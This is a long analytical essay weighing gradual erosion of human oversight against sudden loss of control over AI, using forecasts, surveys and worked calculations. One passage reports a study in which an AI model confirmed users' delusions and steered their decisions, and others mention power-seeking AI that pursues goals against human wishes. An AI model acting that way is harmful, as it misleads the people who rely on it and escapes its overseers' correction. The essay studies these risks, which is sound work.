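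A shock as fast as the one in the worked example would be hard to miss, because in a labour force the size of America's it would add about 720,000 people a month to the unemployed. A shock that came through reduced hiring would be less obvious, because a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone, and people who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that new benefit claims had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years and that young Americans were virtually locked out of the labour market.

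None of these figures can rule out a sudden loss of jobs later. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and AI learns one each year. The employer may need a person for nine years and nobody in the tenth, so employment would stay steady and then fall suddenly. The same reasoning could excuse any failed prediction of mass unemployment, so predictions are more useful with a date and a number. Jacobs recounts in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US* that Amodei predicted in May 2025 that American unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. For it to reach even 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by roughly 240,000 every month from now on, and by more if the rise began later. Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace 6–7% of workers, probably temporarily.

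More capable AI need not mean fewer jobs. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats job displacement and how widely people use AI as separate uncertainties. In two of its five scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one of these, people remain involved in most work and many new roles appear, while in the other, AI displaces workers widely. A third scenario combines slower technical progress with considerable displacement. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and assume no action by the UK government, so they are most useful for checking whether unemployment support would cope in each.

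### Lost jobs and lost bargaining power

Unemployment is much easier to measure than either of the other risks. Governments count it every month, but nobody publishes monthly figures on how many case files go unread, and a permanent loss of control has never happened. Unemployment is also usually easier to reverse. The American rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 and was below 4% by the end of 2021. However, employers had laid off most of those people temporarily and wanted them back. An employer who has replaced a department with software may never want those workers back. Money can replace lost wages, but it does less for people who start their careers in a bad year, whose prospects can suffer long afterwards.

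Workers' bargaining power might not recover. Suppose a claims assessor earns £150 a day and software could do her work for £60. She may keep her job for years because her employer is slow to change. But if she asks for a rise, her employer has a cheaper option, and so does every other employer she could threaten to join. A recession weakens workers in a similar way, but only until firms need staff again. Workers whom software can undercut would regain bargaining power only if the software became more expensive or they moved to work it could not do.

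This loss would not appear in the unemployment rate, though it might appear in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted the number of young people they employed rather than their base pay, so there is no clear sign of it in pay yet.

Fewer junior jobs could also leave too few people able to check what AI does. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level. In an experiment within the survey, some managers read about complex tasks and others about standardised ones. Those who read about complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to human review. These are stated intentions and do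 not show how many jobs will be lost. But many firms train their own experts, and if they cut the junior jobs in which people learn the work, they may lack experienced reviewers in 2035.

### The intelligence curse

According to a 2026 column in The Irish Times, there is a good chance that AI will eventually devastate the labour market and concentrate economic "and so political" power in very few hands. The best-known argument that concentrated economic power would lead to concentrated political power is the "intelligence curse", which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out in a 2025 essay series of that name. The name adapts the "resource curse", the neglect of citizens in some oil-rich states, which is also used as a comparison in the case for gradual disempowerment.

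Drago and Laine expect firms to stop recruiting juniors first and then to replace more senior staff, level by level. As firms and states need fewer people, they gain less from educating people and lose less by ignoring them. The figures on young workers are consistent with the first stage, but they would look the same if the process stopped there or if remote work were the cause.

The main reply is that voting and redistribution can survive without labour income, because a state can tax profits as well as wages. Suppose a country's output is £1,000 billion, of which £600 billion goes to wages and £400 billion to profits, and the state raises £300 billion by taxing both at 30%. If AI halves wages and the lost £300 billion goes to profits instead, tax revenue is unchanged, and voters can elect a government that gives more of it to people without work.

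This works only if the state can tax the profits. If half of the extra £300 billion went to foreign owners whom it could not tax, revenue would fall to £255 billion just as more people needed help. In the British scenario with widespread displacement, much of the profit does go overseas. Votes also need working oversight to be effective. Robodebt, for example, continued through two federal elections. The intelligence curse therefore explains incentives convincingly, but it does not establish that people who lose their economic importance must lose their political influence. They are much more likely to lose it where oversight has already weakened.

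Sudden job losses could even help voters respond. If 2.28 million people lost their incomes within eighteen months, they and their families would form a large, angry voting bloc while most other people still worked, paid taxes and could strike. Losses spread over decades might never produce such a bloc, and by the time people wanted a tax on AI profits, the firms that would pay it might already fund most of the state and employ hardly anyone.

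## Estimating how likely and how advanced each risk is

No loss of control over AI has yet ended in catastrophe, so estimates of that risk depend on forecasts. The erosion of accountability can be tracked through case files, appeal records and timesheets. The welfare ministry, for example, could find out this week how many seconds its reviewers spend on each file. But experts have not agreed how bad such figures must get before the loss of accountability counts as catastrophic.

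The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Even at a hazard rate of 50%, the four years since ChatGPT's release would have had a 6% chance of passing without a catastrophe. AI systems were also much weaker for most of those years than they are today, so the period is a poor guide to the next four years.

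### When AI will reach a given level

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

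On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, users predict when a single general AI system will exist. To count, the system must pass a two-hour conversation test with people trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on set knowledge and programming tests. Since mid-2023, the median forecast has mostly been in the early 2030s.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts gave a much later date for a system that meets a higher standard. Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed the same panel of more than 300 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and about 1,400 members of the public. In April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly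 non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median date if that happened was 2050. Together, the two answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, so quoting "AGI by 2050" as the experts' forecast overstates how likely they think it is by then.

The question was also easy to misread because it was about a future vote of the panel. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert said 23%. Critics pointed out that this did not mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute reworded its report.

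Forecasters have often underestimated short-term AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and AI experts an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025.

One of the 2026 forecasts was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The institute asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

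Individual forecasters also revise their dates quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A ministry should not build a ten-year staffing plan around a date that can move by more than a year in one quarter.

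These misses concern benchmarks, so they do not show that forecasters have also underestimated how fast offices adopt AI or how much harm it does. The panel treats the questions as fairly separate. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its experts raised their rating of AI's likely impact on society by 2040 by an average of only 0.20 points on a ten-level scale.

### How likely a catastrophe is

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore give very different numbers. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts his at 99% or more.

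The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more precise. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the same panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked this separately for a scenario of slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

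| Survey and group | Outcome | Deadline | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
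| AI Impacts, researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same | None | 10% |

The 62% and 2% estimates come from the same panel and differ mainly in how bad the event has to be. Superforecasters put the smaller event at 70%, while the public put it at 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would be a disaster, but a country could recover from it.

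In the AI Impacts answers, the median probability was 10% for extinction through an inability to control AI and 5% for extinction caused by AI in general. The first is one form of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, if naming a cause can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% is too small to base a budget on.

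No one can yet score these forecasts, but they show no obvious jump after four years of unexpectedly fast AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe on the same 10% scale at 12% by 2100, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. The comparison is loose because the 2026 panel has different experts and gives answers for particular scenarios.

An estimate of catastrophic risk depends both on how fast AI will progress and on how likely a catastrophe is at each pace. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Using the panel's figures of a 10% risk if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If a run of impressive models persuades them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the estimated risk rises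 to 6.8%, so tripling the first number slightly less than doubles the second. They would also reach 6.8% if they kept the chance of rapid progress at 20% but raised the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress from 10% to 26%.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Their written reasons suggest they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protections before one killed a tenth of humanity. The answer depends partly on accountability, since a warning helps only where someone has the power to act on it. The response to one such warning, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, is better evidence on this question than another benchmark score.

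Averages also hide how far experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the panel's earlier surveys, disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Two officials who consulted different experts could therefore get quite different answers.

### Multiplying the ways that safety could fail

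Asking for the parts of an estimate shows which of them people disagree about. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do this in "AI Survival Stories". They start by supposing that very powerful AI would destroy humanity and then list four ways in which people might survive:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough;
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the dangerous research;
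- alignment, in which powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- perfect safety, in which people can reliably detect and disable any dangerous system.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed. If those chances are 70%, 90%, 50% and 40%, the probability is 12.6%. Someone who thinks it is below 1% has to say which of the four are much less likely to fail than in this example.

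Multiplying the chances can also mislead. Adding a fifth route with a 50% chance of working would halve the result, even if it was only part of an existing route under another name. The chances are also linked. A government too weak to enforce a ban may be too weak to require good monitoring, so anyone who assumes the ban failed should be less hopeful about monitoring. If this raised the estimated chance that monitoring fails from 40% to 80%, the result would double to 25.2%.

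In a published reply, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh welcomes the method but objects that it omits accumulative risk, the kind Kasirzadeh describes. In the model, a technical plateau ends the danger, but if the danger comes from ordinary AI systems spread through connected institutions, it would remain even if AI never became much more capable. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis in which banks gradually hold less cash and cover their shortages by borrowing from one another, until they face a shock they cannot absorb, although no single bank set out to wreck the economy.

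The objection can change the result considerably. In the example, humanity survives in 87.4% of cases. If each of those cases still carried a 5% chance of an accumulative collapse, the total risk would rise by about 4.4 percentage points, to 17%. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would give much warning of an accumulative collapse. A serious accident might persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous AI, but a connected system can absorb repeated shocks until it is close to its limit, so a lack of accidents may be misleading. Assessing programs one at a time could also miss the danger, because an assessment of each new benefits program would find almost no added risk even if a thousand such programs together were dangerous. Vredenburgh therefore recommends testing the resilience of the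 whole system, much as central banks have run stress tests on banks since the 2008 crisis, and says that researchers still need to develop such tests for AI.

### Indicators of eroding oversight

A single office can start with five indicators. All of them are fairly cheap to collect, and all of them can mislead.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviewers' hours divided by the decisions they approve | Simple cases need little time |
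| Override rate | Share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change | It falls if the software improves and also if reviewers stop checking |
| Success rate of appeals | Share of appeals that claimants win | It leaves out people who never appealed |
| Time to correct an error | Time from the first wrong decision to the remedy | It leaves out errors nobody has found |
| Ability to work without the system | Share of cases staff decide correctly with the software switched off | Staff may prepare for an announced test |

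The reported 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna is alarming on its own, because no one can read a medical file that quickly. Most measurements are harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 claimants receive wrong decisions, 50 appeal and 40 win. The ministry can truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed, although only 4% of the people it wronged got a remedy. Correction times can also mislead. A 2018 report on how quickly the Australian government corrected its errors would have left out most Robodebt debts, because the government had not yet admitted that they were errors.

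Switching the software off for a day is the closest thing an office has to a stress test. It would show whether staff still know the rules, whether they can find the records, and whether anyone remembers how to pay a claimant by hand. The Polish colonoscopy study made a similar comparison for doctors. If a ministry collected all five figures every year, it could measure how fast its capacity declines instead of relying on the assumed rates in Sahoo's model.

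An analyst can calculate accountability elasticity, the term from Stanford Law School, by dividing the percentage growth in an institution's capacity to hold decisions to account by the percentage growth in its output. If the ministry raises its output from 10,000 to 15,000 decisions a day and its capacity for proper reviews from 420 to 462, output grows by 50% and capacity by 10%, so the elasticity is 0.2. The share of decisions that get a proper review falls from 4.2% to 3.1%, whereas an elasticity of 1 would keep it steady.

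Stanford Law School proposes a thought experiment and considers a formula unnecessary. If an institution used its AI system a hundred times as much, who would review the extra decisions? Who could stop the system, investigate a failure, correct its source and answer to the person affected? These questions are useful because the capacities can grow at different rates. A ministry might double its reviewers while the appeals tribunal keeps the same three members, and claimants would then wait for the tribunal.

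An elasticity below 1 is not always a loss. If the software's error rate fell from 1% to 0.5% during the same expansion, the ministry would make 75 errors a day, down from 100, and its 462 reviews would be more than enough to keep pace. The calculation therefore requires a reliable error rate.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the ministry's software makes 10,000 recommendations in a month and the reviewers change 300 of them, an override rate of 3%. For simplicity, assume that they never change a correct recommendation. A year later they change 60, or 0.6%. The supplier credits a software upgrade for the drop, while the staff union blames reviewer exhaustion.

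| | First year | Second year: better software | Second year: less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Errors that reach claimants | 100 | 20 | 340 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 75 | 75 | 15 |

The override rate is the same in both versions of the second year, but seventeen times as many wrong decisions reach claimants in one of them. Planting known errors in the files shows which one is happening. If the reviewers find 75 out of 100, they are still checking and the software has improved, whereas finding only 15 means they have largely stopped checking.

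The same test gives a rough estimate of the true number of errors. If reviewers catch 15% of planted mistakes and correct 60 real ones, there were probably about 400 real errors (60 ÷ 0.15). With only 100 planted files, this estimate is imprecise, and the true number could plausibly be between about 260 and 640. But if reviewers had caught 75 of the planted mistakes, the range would be only 70 to 90, so even a test this small is enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

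Airports already test their staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. A benefits office would have to make the planted mistakes resemble real ones, keep reviewers from recognising them as planted, and remove every planted file before it triggered a letter. The method also tests only for mistakes the office knows how to plant, so it would not have exposed the unlawful rule behind Robodebt.

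### Disempowerment in conversations with an AI assistant

The largest measurement of people handing their judgement to AI comes from private life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

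The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. In severe cases, the assistant confirmed delusions, such as a user's belief that they were being followed, or users let it make many of their decisions. Relying on the assistant was not enough by itself to count, and neither was losing a skill, unless the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

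Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. Some users appeared to act on what the assistant had told them. They sent messages it had drafted and immediately regretted them, or ended relationships over a conspiracy it had confirmed.

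Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Changes in the mix of topics do not explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. But the people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so training an assistant only on such ratings might make the problem worse.

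The classification needs some caution. An AI model graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that even a low error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who later regretted the advice.

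This is indirect evidence about the erosion of accountability. The study concerns consumers of one product and their personal decisions, whereas a benefits officer who approves a wrong debt deprives someone else of the chance of a fair hearing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work could drift away from human values. The study does not test this. It shows that a company can measure reliance across a million conversations while limiting how much it exposes about individual users, and a ministry could measure its staff's reliance on AI in a similar way.

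### Surveys that cover both risks

The closest available work to a direct comparison is a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a single scale for the five years from late 2025. The top rating, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or the collapse of democratic norms. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but did not influence the data or their interpretation, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

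The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no additional measures. They estimated about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the category closest to a sudden loss of control, and about 14% for governance failure, which covers oversight that does not keep pace with AI. The margins of error for the highest-rated risks are around five or six percentage points either way, so the three-point gap between these two risks does not reliably show which is more likely. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for AI that pursues its own goals fell to about 9%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, including the loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment.

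These percentages are much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08% to 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, mainly because the thresholds differ. The institute's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues required a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. The institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is closer to the threshold Saeri and colleagues used. Its experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, similar to several of the Delphi figures.

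The scale probably favours sudden risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster crossing the thresholds than a gradual social change. The horizon is also only five years, while the disempowerment scenarios take a decade or more. Robodebt's unlawful claims came to a little over US$1 billion, so more than eighty schemes of that size would have to occur within five years to count as a catastrophe on financial loss alone.

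The group of experts rating each risk also varied, because each expert scored only the areas they knew. All of them, however, were asked which three risks worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but only twentieth for severity. The experts may have been worried about harms that the severity scale measured poorly, or those outside the area may find overreliance more alarming than specialists do.

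The institute's 2026 panel also forecast democratic decline, which allows another partial comparison. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario is 5%. But a country counts as authoritarian only if it falls into the lowest category of a democracy index. Its benefit offices, tribunals and auditors could lose most of their power over automated decisions long before that.

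Neither survey included a question about the probability that accountability erodes past the point of recovery, which is the outcome to compare with a permanent loss of control. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. A ministry with twenty posts to fill could therefore use their ranking to see which risks to worry about, but would need other evidence to decide which posts would do the most good.

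## Calculating where the next unit of money does most good

A funder with $10 million can only slightly reduce one of these risks, so it needs to know how much good another $10 million would do against each. A risk's total size is a poor guide to this. Cancer causes about three times as much ill health as malaria, for example, but another $1,000 may do far more good against malaria because nets and drugs are cheap and work well.

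### Three factors and their product

The usual tool for this question is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The EA Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at what later became the funder Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the three words into ratios:

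good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. The equation is true by definition, and it is useful because each ratio is easier to estimate than the product.

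Suppose a problem does 1,000 units of harm a year and the world spends $50 million a year on it. If doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem, then spending 1% more, or $500,000, would solve about 0.1% of it and prevent one unit of harm. If the world already spent $500 million a year and nothing else changed, preventing one unit would cost $5 million.

Neglected problems score well in this calculation because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* assumes that returns normally diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of a problem. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that this version of the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection seems right for work that achieves nothing below a minimum size.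 An appeals tribunal with only one of the three members it needs to hear a case is badly neglected, but paying for a second member would do no good without also paying for a third.

Problems differ so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are at least four points apart (a hundredfold difference), and it treats a gap of three points or fewer (up to about thirtyfold) as a close call. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it does not believe this, because a very high score may be a mistake.

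The result also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the problem. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. Accountability is especially easy to define in different ways. Governments spend billions on courts, auditors and ombudsmen, so accountability in general is not neglected, but very few people study how humanity might permanently lose influence through automation. Under the framework, the analyst counts only effort aimed directly at the problem, and lowers the tractability score where others already do much of the work indirectly. The analyst must also use the same definition for all three factors. Combining the importance of a permanent loss of human influence with the neglectedness of research on benefit reviewers would produce an enormous score that applies to neither problem.

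### How 80,000 Hours treats the two risks

The 80,000 Hours list puts power-seeking AI at the top, meaning systems that gain power in pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Of the problems listed, it is the closest to a sudden loss of control. Gradual disempowerment is among the emerging challenges, which 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes as more speculative for now. The detailed profiles of the two problems include some material on each factor but no scores.

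| Factor | Power-seeking AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Possible extinction or permanent loss of control; other people's probabilities but none of its own | Possibly an existential catastrophe; no probability |
| Tractability | A long list of technical and policy approaches; no estimate of what doubling the effort would solve | Best measures unclear; no estimate |
| Neglectedness | About 300 people on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, 1,100 in a 2025 count, now perhaps a few thousand | No headcount or spending figure |

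Disagreement about the probabilities explains much of this reluctance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* reports that when the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his 2021 report for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, a difference of about 13 points on a scale where four points normally settle a ranking. An importance score would therefore depend mostly on which reviewer the analyst believed. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the order of the list then rests on judgement, and 80,000 Hours says it is pretty sure the order is wrong in at least some ways.

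Gradual disempowerment might score best on neglectedness. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimates in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, while only tens work directly to stop people using AI to concentrate power. Todd gives no figure for gradual disempowerment. If 30 people worked on it, it would be about 33 times as neglected as alignment and control, an advantage of three points. But Todd writes that nobody has yet made a convincing proposal for preventing it. If doubling the effort solved only a thirtieth as much of the problem as it would for alignment, that would cancel the advantage.

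The profile of gradual disempowerment lists other reasons to doubt the problem's importance. Advanced AI might help people avoid the problem if they first deal with the other dangers, or the outcome might not be catastrophic. Todd still thinks the right person could do even more good by pioneering an emerging issue like this one than by working on the top three.

Ordinary oversight is not on 80,000 Hours' list. Until June 2025 the list included improving institutional decision-making, which would have covered some oversight. 80,000 Hours removed that topic, along with other "meta" problems, because it could not easily rank a general way of solving problems against the problems themselves. It still calls the topic very important. We therefore can't infer from the list that benefit reviewers are a poor use of money.

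### Yearly hazards and one-time risks

Suppose one adviser estimates a 0.3% chance each year that accountability will collapse, and another estimates a 5% chance that the arrival of superintelligence will cause a catastrophe. The two estimates cannot be compared until they cover the same period.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from transition risks, also called step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A transition risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its total need not depend on how long the move takes. A hazard rate describes a state risk, and a one-time risk is a transition risk.

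To convert a hazard rate, start with the chance that nothing happens. If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times, so the chance that the event happens at some point is

1 − (1 − h)^T

A yearly hazard of 0.3% gives a 5% chance of collapse within 17 years and a 13.9% chance within 50. Multiplying 0.3% by 50 gives 15%, which is slightly too high because collapse can happen only once.

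A constant hazard doesn't fit erosion well, because the hazard should rise if oversight weakens a little each year. A hazard that climbed steadily from almost nothing to 0.6% in the fiftieth year would produce about the same total risk over 50 years as a constant 0.3% a year, but only about 2.5% in the first 20 years, compared with 5.8%. Loss of control may also not be a one-time risk. If each of five successive generations of AI brought a separate 5% risk, the total would be 22.6%. Treating the danger as a single transition assumes that people who get through it are safe afterwards, perhaps because reliable systems then guard against unreliable ones.

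The distinction between the two risks affects whether to slow AI down. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so delaying it would expose people to those risks for longer. If those risks total 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from superintelligence's arrival by more than that. The trade-off is different for the erosion of accountability because more capable AI could speed it up, in which case a delay might reduce both risks.

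### A comparison with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose the worst outcome, such as human extinction, is a loss of 100 units, and erosion past the point of recovery is a loss of 40, because people would survive but with little say over their future. Each year for 50 years, erosion has a 0.3% chance of passing that point, and the sudden catastrophe has a one-time risk of 5%.

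The expected loss is 5% × 100 = 5.0 units from the sudden catastrophe and 13.9% × 40 = 5.6 units from erosion. But if the sudden catastrophe happens, there will be no institutions left to erode, so the loss from erosion counts only in the 95% of cases where people avoid the catastrophe, which reduces it to 5.3 units.

By this calculation, the next unit of money does slightly more good when spent on preventing erosion than on preventing sudden catastrophes. The gap is about a twentieth of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale, and small changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking.

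| Assumption changed | Expected loss from erosion | Expected loss from sudden catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Horizon of 20 years instead of 50 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Erosion costs 35 units instead of 40 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Yearly hazard of 0.2% instead of 0.3% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Sudden risk of 10% instead of 5% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Sudden risk of 2% instead of 5% | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The ranking changes if the horizon falls below about 47 years, or if the loss from erosion falls below about 38 units. Research could not settle either value. A finance ministry that plans for 20 years and a foundation that plans for 50 could agree on every probability and still rank the risks differently. Whether a world without human influence is 35% or 40% as bad as extinction is a moral judgement that hardly anyone could claim to make so precisely.

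The figure of 40 units also depends on the loss being permanent. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, which courts and governments eventually corrected, would score very low on this scale. Scandals like these are fairly common, so an analyst who combined their probability with the loss from permanent disempowerment would greatly overstate the risk from erosion. Combining the frequency of incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face with the loss from extinction would overstate the risk from sudden AI catastrophes in the same way.

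### How much of each risk the money removes

The expected loss from a risk is what a complete solution would be worth. The value of a grant is that loss multiplied by the share of the risk it removes.

Removing all the erosion would save 5.3 of the 10.3 units of expected losses, while removing the whole sudden risk would save only 4.7, because the people saved would then face the erosion. Removing the sudden risk would therefore leave expected losses of 5.6.

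Suppose $10 million could remove 2% of the erosion risk or 0.5% of the sudden risk. Spending it on erosion would save 0.106 units and spending it on the sudden catastrophe would save 0.024, so erosion would be the better choice by more than four to one. If the two percentages were swapped, the savings would be 0.027 and 0.094, and the sudden catastrophe would be the better choice by three and a half to one. The analysis of hazards and horizons produced a gap of only 6%, while uncertainty about what the money achieves can easily be a factor of ten. With these expected losses, work on the sudden risk would save more if the share of its risk removed per dollar were only about 12% larger than the share removed by work on erosion.

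Tractability is the factor we know least about. The experts in the Delphi survey thought that practical safeguards would roughly halve the risk from AI pursuing its own goals, but nobody asked them what the safeguards would cost. 80,000 Hours calls tractability typically the hardest of its factors to score, because it requires a forecast of what work will achieve, while the others mostly describe what already exists. It suggests looking for measures that researchers have tested or, failing that, promising ones that someone could test cheaply. Oversight meets that standard fairly well, since a ministry can plant errors in its files this month and see whether extra reviewers catch more of them. An AI developer can test whether a monitor catches misbehaving agents, but it cannot observe how much that reduces the chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

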